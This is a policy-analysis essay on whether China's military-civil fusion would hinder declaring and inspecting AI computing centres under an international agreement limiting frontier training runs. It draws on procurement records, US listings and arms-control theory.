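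American intelligence agencies normally use "moderate confidence" for a judgement based on credible and plausible information that isn't corroborated well enough to justify higher confidence. If the committees meant the same, outsiders should treat the channel as likely but unproven. Outsiders cannot examine the sources, and the report has a classified annex.

A cyber unit would have an obvious interest in Zhipu. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the company's newest model was the most capable at cyber tasks of any open-weight model released so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. An American developer found that the model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

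But the bureau could have downloaded that model without visiting. The visitors kept coming back in person, so they presumably wanted something more, perhaps technical support, early access to unreleased models or joint research, all of which would count as a direct sale or shared research. They might also have come to discuss the company's own security. None of these purposes would require the bureau to use Zhipu's training chips, and the committees placed the visitors at a headquarters rather than a computing centre.

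There is some older evidence of shared research. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Seyfferth (2026) summarises, four of Zhipu's founders worked on an AI project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. This makes the founders' links to the security state more plausible, but funding for a research project is weak evidence of what the company does now. Chinese intelligence also includes civilian agencies, so the PLA may not have been involved.

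### What the American lists assert

Three of the five companies are on US government lists. The Pentagon listed Alibaba and Baidu, and the Commerce Department listed Zhipu. The two lists are based on different laws, and neither law requires officials to show that a company does military work on its own computers.

The Pentagon's list comes from Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for the 2021 financial year. A company can qualify as a "Chinese military company" if the PLA owns or controls it, if it acts on the PLA's behalf, or if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. This last category is much wider and can include companies that have a research partnership with China's industry ministry or premises in a zone set up for fusion. To list a company, the Pentagon must also find that it provides commercial services, manufactures, produces or exports,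 and that it operates directly or indirectly in the United States (Department of Defense, 2026).

The Pentagon listed Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026, but accounts of the date differ because it published the list twice. It announced a version on 13 February and then withdrew it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* describes the February publication as an error. The Pentagon released the lasting version on 8 June and printed it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 10 June.

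DLA Piper found only one notable difference between the two versions, the return of two memory-chip makers that the February list had dropped. The four-month gap therefore does not indicate that the Pentagon had gathered new evidence against Alibaba or Baidu.

A listing at first mainly damaged a company's reputation, but WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains that Congress has since attached penalties to it. For example, the Pentagon may not buy from listed companies or contract with firms whose lobbyists also represent listed companies. These penalties give companies a motive to deny military ties whether or not they have them. Companies may also worry about how foreign officials would use a declaration of their sites.

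Alibaba sued the US defense department over its listing in June. It told the Global Times that it was neither a Chinese military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", and called the decision arbitrary and capricious (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). Baidu has also rejected its listing as baseless. In October a federal judge ruled that the government could not deny Pentagon contracts to companies for sharing lobbyists with Alibaba, according to *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026). The ruling left Alibaba on the list. The challenge to the listing itself may be more informative, since the Pentagon will have to defend its reasons before a judge, although it could keep any classified evidence from the public.

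The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, saying that the company's AI research was advancing China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. American exporters now need a licence to send it goods or technology covered by US export rules. Officials can list a company if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

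Such broad standards are of little use to an inspector, though they may be reasonable for deciding whom American companies should trade with. The Pentagon could list a company for a research partnership even if it had no military customer in its data centres, and could leave out a company that rents half its chips to the navy.

### Where the five companies stand

The public evidence of a close tie to the PLA is strongest for Zhipu. The visits suggest a direct sale or shared research, if the committees have understood them correctly. The founders' earlier project makes shared research somewhat more likely. The October 2024 request for GLM adds little evidence, because the buyer wanted the models on a military network.

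There is good evidence that the PLA has downloaded DeepSeek's models, but any closer tie is only alleged. In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not independently verify the procurement records the official cited. If the official was right, DeepSeek has made direct sales to the PLA or something close to them.

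Two other findings about DeepSeek are weaker evidence of ties to the PLA than they may seem. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the US commerce secretary about the American chip maker Nvidia. According to the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026), documents showed that Nvidia had given technical support for a DeepSeek model that the PLA later used. That matters for export controls, but it does not prove that either company worked for the PLA. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* describes an earlier House investigation that connected DeepSeek with state-backed research infrastructure, including Zhejiang Lab, but state backing does not necessarily mean military involvement.

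Alibaba is harder to classify because it sells so many things. The purchasing records show demand for Qwen on the PLA's own machines, which again amounts to a download or resale. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that a White House memo accused Alibaba of giving the PLA technical support for operations against American targets. Alibaba called the accusation false, and the newspaper could not verify it. Such support would be a direct sale. It could also involve Alibaba's own data centres, since the company runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, but the public evidence does not settle this.

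Moonshot has the weakest documented connection, because its Kimi model appears only in the May request for models on an isolated network. The evidence of Baidu's connection comes almost entirely from the Pentagon's determination. The purchasing records that Prokerala describes do not mention Ernie, and the legal standard is too broad to show which tie the Pentagon relied on. Baidu also rents out computing power, so military customers could have used its chips without asking for its models.

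None of this evidence shows military work running on a cluster that one of the five companies uses for frontier training. That absence is some evidence against such sharing, because American officials have wanted to restrict these companies for years and the House committees' Republican chairmen had strong reason to publicise such a finding if they could. But a shared cluster is also the tie that outsiders are least likely to see. The PLA does not have to publish a request for bids when it rents chips under a classified contract, and only the operator holds the customer records and computing logs that would be the best proof of sharing. American intelligence agencies may know more than they have released.

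The first premise is therefore unproven for the companies' own training sites. The PLA clearly benefits from their models, and at least Zhipu may be working with it more closely. But to show that inspectors would see military secrets, a sceptic still needs evidence of how the chips are used, which for Alibaba and Baidu means finding out who rents them.

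## Which Chinese computing centres are military, civilian or mixed

The PLA rents chips from commercial companies. Its Joint Logistics Support Force awarded Paratera, a listed company that sells computing power, a contract worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) for time on GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. The contract appears in WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which summarises a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records from 2019 to 2025. At $2 per chip per hour, the money would pay for less than three days' use of the entire hypothetical 20,000-chip centre. The PLA uses the chips over a network, so its staff don't have to enter the building.

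A contract like this shows that at least one Chinese data centre is open to military work, but an inspector could not tell from it which centre that is or whether anyone trains frontier models there.

### Four classes of site

What matters to an inspector is who runs a site and how military work gets into it.

| Class | How the military uses the site | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Military-run | The PLA or one of its institutes owns and operates the chips | A tender for hardware that a PLA unit will install on its own premises |
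| Mixed | A civilian body runs the site, but the military has a lasting presence there, such as staff, reserved chips or an archive of secret files | Contracts for dedicated equipment, or project files from both kinds of user |
| Civilian with remote military customers | Military users buy time over a network and leave nothing behind when the contract ends | Rental contracts, customer accounts and computing logs |
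| Civilian with no military customers | None | A complete and honest customer list |

A civilian site with remote military customers is also mixed, in the broad sense used so far, while those customers' jobs are running. It has its own row because a remote customer can move its work elsewhere before inspectors arrive, which would be much harder for a naval institute with its own racks.

Ownership is easy to establish but often doesn't show who uses a computing centre. A cluster owned by a PLA academy is military, while one owned by a city government could serve hospitals, a missile designer or both. Published tenders are better evidence because they record which buyer wants which machine or service, although a tender for rented computing may not identify the building that will supply it.

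American listings use standards too broad to show whether a particular site is military. According to the research firm Kharon, when the Pentagon listed Alibaba, it alleged only that the company was "indirectly affiliated" with China's state assets agency and affiliated with a state technology regulator. Tencent is on the same list (Fortune, 2026), so treating a listing as proof of military use would mean classifying much of China's commercial cloud industry as military.

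Satellite images help analysts estimate a site's size but not identify its customers. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate the power and computing capacity of 96 large AI data centres. The largest sites it names are in the United States and Malaysia.

### Who owns the clusters

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites industry conference figures that put the country's AI computing capacity at 788 EFLOPS by June 2025. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second, which is what 1,000 of the invented chips can do at full speed. The market research firm IDC expected the total to reach 2,782 EFLOPS by 2028. Tao also cites estimates that China has roughly 15 percent of the world's AI computing and the United States about 70 percent.

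The most detailed public inventory is *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American policy organisation SCSP. It counts 207 AI data centres with Chinese owners, of which 106 were operating by early 2025 and 101 had only been announced. Every mainland region except Tibet had at least one. The 94 operating centres with a known capacity total about 350 EFLOPS, equivalent to an average of 3,700 of the invented chips each. That average is rough because it includes unbuilt phases and mixes figures for different kinds of arithmetic. A site would need about 8,000 such chips to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, so the typical centre would fall outside the simple agreement described earlier.

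Companies probably own the sites that matter most for frontier training. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories rather than the government are developing China's most capable models. Worldwide, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to more than 80 percent in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The share could be lower in China because local governments build so many centres there, but Chinese companies are expanding fast. Alibaba alone wants 20 gigawatts of cloud data centres by 2032, according to TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip as it targets 20GW* (2026), which is slightly more than the 19.6-gigawatt combined capacity of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database.

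Chinese companies use some chips located abroad. The New York Times reported in November 2026 that Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose main customer and backer was Alibaba, had bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips (investigation summarised in Stanciuc 2026, *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*). A Megaspeed subsidiary ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and Alibaba and its customers could use such chips remotely. If China declared only the sites on its own territory, it would leave this centre out.

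Telecom operators and local governments own or run many of the other centres. Strider and SCSP identified 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers, including 77 government bodies, most of them local. Since 2017, 25 of the 318 have done AI research with a PLA-affiliated institute. China Telecom, for example, published a paper in 2025 with the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university. Adding parent companies brought the total to 856 organisations, 88 of which had some tie to the military, the defence industry or an organisation under American restrictions.

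Strider and SCSP count a company as having a military tie if it is registered as a PLA supplier, whatever it sells, or if the US government calls it a Chinese military company. A company with such a tie may own one centre or twenty, and may do no military work in any of them, so it would be wrong to conclude that a tenth of China's AI computing is military.

The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, a local centre that two state-owned companies set up with Huawei, advertises "smart military" services, including drone development and the analysis of images for combat. Strider and SCSP do not identify any military customers, so the centre could belong in any of the three civilian or mixed classes.

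The government has tried to steer data centre construction through a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". It designates eight hub regions, four around the big eastern and southern cities and Chengdu-Chongqing, and four in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, where clean energy is plentiful. Guidelines from 2023 call for 60 percent of new capacity to go into the hubs and encourage operators to move model training west. Each hub contains many separate data centres, so a whole hub can't sensibly be called civilian or military. In Guizhou, for example, a bank's data centre could stand next to one that rents chips to an arms manufacturer.

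State-backed laboratories run clusters too. In 2020, Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen opened Cloud Brain II, a cluster of Huawei chips with a capacity of about 1 EFLOPS. The following year, it released a large language model with Baidu. It has planned a 16 EFLOPS successor, which would be large enough for a training run at the 10^26 threshold. Outsiders would need the laboratory's user records to find out whether the PLA uses these machines.

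### A supercomputing centre with military clients

National supercomputing centres are the clearest case of civilian and military users sharing a site. China's first opened in Tianjin in 2009, and others followed in cities including Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Chengdu. The Tianjin centre serves more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies, according to Yee's CNN report *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) designed the centre's Tianhe-1A, which was the world's fastest supercomputer in late 2010.

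The evidence about what those clients do there comes from an alleged theft. In February 2026 an anonymous account offered to sell what it said was more than 10 petabytes of data linked to NUDT and two state-owned aircraft manufacturers. The samples appeared to include documents marked "secret" and simulations of bombs and missiles. CNN could not verify where the data came from, but several experts thought on first assessment that the leak was genuine. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, said the samples were "exactly what I would expect" from the centre.

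If the leak is real, Tianjin is a mixed site, because military clients have kept secret files there. Even if the leak is fake, the centre has defence agencies among its clients, so it would at least count as civilian with remote military customers. Either way, an inspector with free access to its storage could come across weapons research.

This is good evidence for the sceptic's second premise, that inspection would expose military secrets, but only if an agreement would send inspectors to Tianjin. Physics simulations need very precise arithmetic, whereas AI training uses much less precise numbers, so a machine can be good at simulation and mediocre at AI training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compares Japan's Fugaku with Microsoft's Eagle. They score about the same on the standard supercomputing test, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast at low-precision arithmetic. A centre that simulates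 missiles may therefore have too little AI capacity to come under an agreement on frontier training.

The separation may not last, because Chinese policy calls for data centres to combine ordinary computing, AI computing and supercomputing, partly to stretch a limited supply of AI chips. If Tianjin added a large AI cluster to its existing machines, the agreement would cover a building where military clients already keep their work.

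### Zhejiang Lab and its co-founder

Alibaba helped found Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, in 2017. The New York Times found that the lab's researchers have worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games. One postdoctoral researcher at the lab wrote a paper with scholars from a Chinese air force academy. They used computer simulations to study how to destroy or drive away a foreign aircraft carrier group supporting an island's independence, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026).

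Wang Jian, the lab's director, also served as an expert adviser to NUDT in 2025. Wang built Alibaba's cloud business and was once its chief technology officer.

Alibaba called the allegations groundless. It denied providing services to the military and said the terms of its cloud service forbid any military use.

On this evidence the lab does military research, but that does not settle how to class its computers. Some of its research used Nvidia chips, but the Times could not establish whether they had come from Megaspeed, and there was no evidence that the carrier simulation ran on Megaspeed's chips. The air force academy could have run the simulation on its own server, since a war game of this kind may need little computing. Zhejiang Lab is probably a mixed site, because people who do military research there are likely to use its computers. An inspector would still want to see job records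 before classing it as mixed.

Alibaba co-founded a lab that works with the air force, but this does not make its data centres mixed sites. They would have a military connection if the lab rented Alibaba's chips for its air force work. Stanciuc reports that it is unclear whether any of Megaspeed's chips went from Alibaba to the lab. The terms of service are not much help in finding out, because they could give Alibaba grounds to close a customer's account only after it had discovered what the customer was doing.

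### A cloud region that rents chips to the PLA

A military research institute might rent 500 chips for three months in a commercial cloud region, a group of data centres that a provider sells as a single service. The institute would send its jobs over the network, and the provider's software would assign them to whatever chips were free. The work could run in the same hall as a frontier training run one day and in another building the next. When the contract ended, the provider would wipe the storage and rent the chips to someone else, leaving only the contract, an account and some logs as evidence of the work.

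While the contract lasts, the region is a civilian site with remote military customers. If the institute insisted on chips that nobody else could use, the building holding them would become a mixed site. Buyers with secrets to protect may well insist on such chips. McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA request from July 2024 for 10 million core hours on a "physical" supercomputer cluster, with Nvidia V100 or A100 chips available. "Physical" may mean that the unit wanted particular machines rather than a share of a common pool. Ten million core hours is about 1,140 processor cores running for a year, a small fraction of a large data centre.

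A provider might not know that it has a military customer. WireScreen traced 374 companies that supply the PLA and related buyers with computing equipment. Some were single-employee shells that existed only to bid for one buyer under American restrictions, and some had switched from trading food to distributing GPUs in a day. A company like that could just as easily open a cloud account. Paratera adds another intermediary because it is an aggregator, selling computing power that may come from other companies' data centres. The owner of the chips could then declare in good faith, but wrongly, that the site had no military customers.

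China's computing policy will probably make it harder to track which centres are military, civilian or mixed. Strider and SCSP note that the policy encourages providers to replace long leases with on-demand and pay-as-you-go services. A site with no military customers when China files its declaration could acquire one a week later.

### What the PLA buys for itself

Most of the PLA requests for AI chips that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for machines on the military's own premises. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, along with versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures. Another request, in July, was for a server with Nvidia H20 chips to run simulations. In January 2025 a logistics department of the Central Military Commission announced plans to buy one server with eight H100s, according to the analysis firm Exovera.

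WireScreen's broader set of records includes more than 540 that name a particular chip. Nvidia's A100 appears most often, in 177 records, although the United States banned its export to China in October 2022. The buyers came from every major branch of the PLA. One cyber unit wanted A100-class servers to run a password-cracking program. The buyers also included units that work on simulations of nuclear explosions, according to Tom's Hardware.

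The largest contract in the data, worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million), went to the distributor Digital China for a cluster of 474 linked servers at NUDT. If every server held eight chips as fast as the invented ones, the cluster would have 3,792 chips and would need just over two years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of A100s would take longer, because the A100 is much slower. NUDT's cluster is a serious research machine and is clearly military-run, but it would fall below the threshold of the simple agreement.

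Universities and civilian research institutes buy on an even smaller scale. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the Washington research organisation C4ADS, found that they bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. C4ADS says that some of these buyers' academic status obscured ties to military and intelligence bodies.

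These records may overstate or understate what the PLA has bought. Not every request led to a delivery, since WireScreen reports that some tenders failed and some suppliers ran short. The Wire China accordingly describes the chips as sought by the PLA, although WireScreen's own headline says the PLA acquired them. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello 2026) points out that sellers often put American chips in Chinese-branded servers. An inspector therefore could not rely on the label. The records also omit classified purchases, and a study of export-controlled chips will tend to miss any cluster the PLA builds from Huawei chips, which would be the natural choice for a large secret project. McFaul and Bresnick found that many requests required domestic technology, and they say they cannot judge from their documents how much the PLA uses American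 chips.

*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, by Webster, makes the boldest claim about the PLA's own facilities. It suggests that a new military complex in south-west Beijing could hide a campus for developing artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. According to Webster, the Financial Times reported that the high-security site covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Webster adds that a nearby lake could supply cooling and partly mask the heat.

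These are reasons to think a large cluster would fit there. Webster found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, and describes the search as preliminary and non-specialist. The article argues that the Communist Party would conceal any evidence, but the same could be said of every closed military site in China. Webster thinks the complex is probably a wartime command centre, which would also need guards and underground rooms. The complex is military, but the idea that anyone trains AI models there is speculation.

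### How much frontier capacity is in each class

Nobody outside China can put reliable percentages on the four classes. Chinese owners stopped reporting their machines to the Top500, the main international ranking of supercomputers, in 2022. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its worldwide dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of existing cluster performance, and it omits the names of Chinese systems and rounds their specifications. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* withholds its method for finding Chinese systems because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had disappeared or begun to carry malware. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent other researchers from matching a cluster to its owner and then to a military contract.

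A rough reading of the public evidence suggests that the military runs a small share of China's frontier training capacity. On the generous assumptions above, NUDT's cluster would be about half a percent of the 788 EFLOPS that China reported in 2025, and no public record shows the PLA training a frontier model. A secret military cluster of Huawei chips could raise that share considerably.

Mixed sites exist, but the best-documented ones are supercomputing centres and perhaps state laboratories, which do not appear to train China's leading models. They are still worth watching because of Pengcheng's planned cluster.

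Most frontier capacity is therefore probably in civilian company data centres, some of which may have remote military customers. The public record does not show which ones do, and even the operators' records may not name the real customer. The sceptic's first premise holds for Tianjin and probably for Zhejiang Lab, but it is unproven for the sites that an agreement on frontier training would mainly cover.

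## Why mixed sites are hard to declare and inspect

A government may keep inspectors out even when it has nothing forbidden to hide. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. It had suspended its secret weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but American intelligence agencies went on presuming that it had them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that Saddam Hussein's government resisted inspections because the United States was trying to organise its overthrow and could have used what inspectors learned. The inspections never reassured Washington, which contributed to the 2003 war.

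Beijing could likewise turn inspectors away from a computing centre that had broken no training rules. The refusal would be weak evidence of cheating, but the agreement would still fail.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals so rarely agree to limit their arms, even though the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016 and mutual restraint could save them all money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. But access that would expose cheating also exposes other things, so an agreement needs enough transparency to deter cheating without giving the inspecting state a military advantage it would rather use than keep the deal.

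Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period a secret effort succeeds with probability λ, and monitoring catches the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps to the deal if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is the value the deal creates, which a cheat would lose. G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than if the other side caught and punished it, and k is the cost of trying. λ appears on the left because a successful effort becomes obvious and also ends the deal.

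Suppose a secret training run has a 20 percent chance of success in a given period, S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.4. Monitoring then has to catch at least 75 percent of attempts. The host's security limits how much monitoring it can accept. If its other secrets are in different buildings, it might safely accept monitoring that catches 95 percent, which leaves a wide range that both sides could agree to. If a naval institute works among the chips, the host might accept no more than 60 percent, and no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

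These numbers are invented, but they show that the sceptic's second premise is a matter of degree. Every inspection exposes something, but this blocks an agreement only if convincing monitoring would expose more than a government can tolerate. The value of the deal matters too. If S doubled to 4, perhaps because an accident had frightened both governments, monitoring would need to catch only 25 percent of attempts, and the centre with the naval institute could be opened to inspectors after all.

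The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Inspectors could check the first at a few large plants, but for the second they might have to search many military bases. The trade-off also depends on the host state. A country that controls its press and keeps the relevant work in military hands has more to lose from inspection than one with a free press and civilian-owned sites, where much of what inspectors would see is already public. On this count, China would lose more than the United States from the same inspection, even if neither had soldiers in its data centres.

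Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War superpowers. The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40 percent of global arming over two centuries. In the interwar years, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The cases show that the trade-off recurs in very different settings, although other disputes also divided these states.

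### Four kinds of technology

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use two properties to explain why some technologies with civilian uses are easier to control than others. The first is distinguishability, or how easily one can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Kot later applied this property to American export controls. The second is integration, or how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated.

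Low distinguishability means a state needs closer monitoring to detect a breach. High integration makes that monitoring more dangerous for the host, because inspectors are more likely to see other weapons or products that use the same technology or share the site.

| | Military use is easy to distinguish | Military use is hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Niche technology** | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites. States reached agreements with few difficulties over monitoring | Nuclear and chemical technology. States accepted intrusive inspections |
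| **Widely used technology** | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles. States relied on their own intelligence or restricted what inspectors could see | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970. States reached almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination the "dead zone". Their dataset has 29 episodes from 24 technologies, because several technologies changed category over time. Five episodes fall in the dead zone. Governments reached no agreement on four of them, and the fifth, modern biotechnology, is covered by a treaty without verification protocols.

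Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time, as happened with rockets. When the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces in 1964, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force. The United States wanted extensive inspections to tell them apart, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos and building larger rockets for space. American analysts could then tell the two apart, and the governments agreed on limits without inspections.

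By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the American and Soviet armed forces both depended on equipment in orbit. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington regarded as civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

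The satellite case is persuasive because the same two rivals were reaching agreements on missiles at the time. The evidence for the dead zone as a whole is weaker. One of its five episodes concerns motor vehicles, which few governments have had much reason to limit by treaty. Vaynman and Volpe also made their own judgments about the two properties, for technologies whose diplomatic history they already knew.

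They expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because only access to a system's inner workings would reveal a military purpose, and states would fear that such access would expose other forces and products. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they possess. But they are considering military applications, such as the software in a weapon, and inspectors under an agreement on frontier training would be checking something else.

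### Where frontier training fits

Inspectors would be bad at telling military training from civilian training, because an operator can switch a cluster from one to the other in the time it takes to load a different job. A site's location gives some indication, since the navy probably uses a cluster inside a naval base, but a cluster outside any military site may still be used for military work.

If a rule covered every run above 10^26 FLOP, whoever ordered it, inspectors would not have to distinguish military work from civilian work. They would have to distinguish one very large run from other work, such as many small runs or answering customers' queries. That is still difficult, but it depends on a quantity that instruments might measure. Similarly, nuclear inspectors account for fissile material at civilian plants without having to judge the government's intentions.

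AI in general is highly integrated, with models and chips spreading through both the economy and the armed forces. In the *Online Appendix* to their article, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) briefly rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as highly integrated, with military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish, which puts both in the dead zone. They left both out of the dataset because neither is a weapon, and they warn that governments have had little reason to limit such technologies.

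Frontier training is much rarer than AI use, because only a few companies have clusters large enough for it. A building used only for frontier training would in some ways resemble a uranium enrichment plant, where inspectors learn a lot about one activity and little about the rest of the country's forces. In practice, operators also use their chips to serve customers and rent chips out. Frontier training is therefore at the edge of the dead zone, and how companies and armed forces share buildings could move it further in or out.

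### What military-civil fusion makes worse

Fusion mainly increases the integration of military and civilian work. If the PLA keeps racks or files in a commercial data centre, an inspector counting chips may see military work. Fusion also makes the two kinds of work harder to distinguish, though less directly. Shell companies can hide a military customer, and firms that drop the word "fusion" from their reports make their military connections harder to trace. Kot's point about state control also matters here, because foreign governments may distrust a genuinely civilian site if they think Beijing could redirect it.

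Most of the difficulty in declaring and inspecting mixed sites comes from the technology and from the rivalry between China and the United States. Even if Beijing abandoned military-civil fusion and the PLA removed its staff and equipment from every civilian centre, each cluster could still train a military model the following week. PLA units would still download open-weight models, and companies would still want to hide their training methods from American competitors. The United States has the same difficulty without a policy of that name, as the Pentagon's use of Claude shows.

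Ending fusion would remove one danger, that inspecting a civilian company also means inspecting the PLA. The second premise is therefore strong for a place like Tianjin but much weaker for a company cluster with no military users.

### What a declaration gives away

Declaring sites would create risks for Beijing even before any inspector arrived. The most obvious is that a list of large clusters would show an enemy what to attack. In a war, destroying a few of them could set back both the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe raise this worry about civilian factories that could switch to military production, since an enemy could use information about them to plan attacks or sabotage.

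Governments have accepted the risk of disclosing sensitive locations before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), a study by Mauricio Baker, notes that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities to international inspectors. Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The location of an AI cluster is no more secret than that of a missile base, so having to disclose it is unlikely to prevent an agreement on its own.

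Figures on capacity could be more sensitive because they would help a rival estimate how quickly China could mobilise computing in a crisis. The naval institute uses 4,000 of the hypothetical centre's 20,000 chips. If the state requisitioned the laboratory's share, the navy would have five times as much computing without buying or installing anything. A national declaration would let foreign planners repeat this calculation for every site.

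Third, declaring AI chips could bring American sanctions, a fear that may already have led China to withdraw from the Top500, a prestigious ranking of supercomputers. A Chinese scientist involved in the submissions told the South China Morning Post that they had "halted indefinitely" because relations with the United States had worsened (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the ranking, speculated that having the world's top machine might provoke Washington into restricting more technology, according to Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*. If fear of sanctions could keep China out of a voluntary ranking, it could also make officials reluctant to file a compulsory list of AI chips.

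China returned to the top of the TOP500 ranking in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen. *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (TOP500, 2026) reports that it runs on a custom Chinese processor. Its owners may have felt freer to publish because Washington was less able to cut off their supplies, but the announcement gives no reason, and one machine is weak evidence. If this explanation is right, Beijing should find declarations easier as Chinese chips replace American ones.

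For now, a Chinese frontier developer that honestly declared where it trains could lose access to the chips it uses. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, people in the industry described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, reports that frontier training in China still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, which companies reached through partners abroad. An honest declaration would therefore give American officials a list of the arrangements they have been trying to restrict, and the foreign partners could lose business as well.

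This drawback has little to do with PLA secrets, and Washington could reduce it. It might promise not to use declarations in export-control cases, for instance, though Congress would probably object to ignoring evidence of smuggling. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese contacts asked for removal from American sanctions and risk lists more often than any other concession. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying for removal, so a bargain that rewards companies for being open may be possible.

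### What inspectors would learn, and why leaving a site out is risky

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists what inspectors might examine to confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold: the chips, how busy they are, the connections between them, the network traffic and the workloads themselves. The same evidence could show inspectors which centres support national-security work, where the country is short of computing capacity and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

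These disclosures would harm different organizations. A laboratory would worry about competitors copying its methods, whether or not the PLA was a customer. The navy would worry about its job records, since a sudden rise in computing before an exercise might reveal preparations even if nobody read the files. Shortages of power or network capacity interest military planners because they show which power line or network switch would be worth attacking. An operator can cover a secret design during an inspection, but can't hide a shortage this way because it shows up in the performance figures inspectors collect.

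The problem is greatest when an AI data centre is on military land. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inspections and even tracking chips may be much harder there, because sensitive information is more likely to leak. On their way to the server hall, inspectors might pass aircraft or communications equipment unrelated to AI.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that inspectors must confirm both that declared computing obeys the rules and that nobody is using undeclared computing to break them. The second task requires an account of all known data centres, including the naval institute's share of the hypothetical one, so China would probably not avoid these difficulties by leaving mixed sites off its list.

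Outsiders would probably notice a large omission. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of verification methods, relies on an analysis which found that a facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips can be detected. The review cautions that the figure comes from a single study and that researchers have not examined active concealment enough. The hypothetical centre has about twice that capacity. Foreign analysts who found it would have to guess whether Beijing had left it out to protect a naval secret or to hide a violation, and they would learn from the omission that the site was unusually sensitive.

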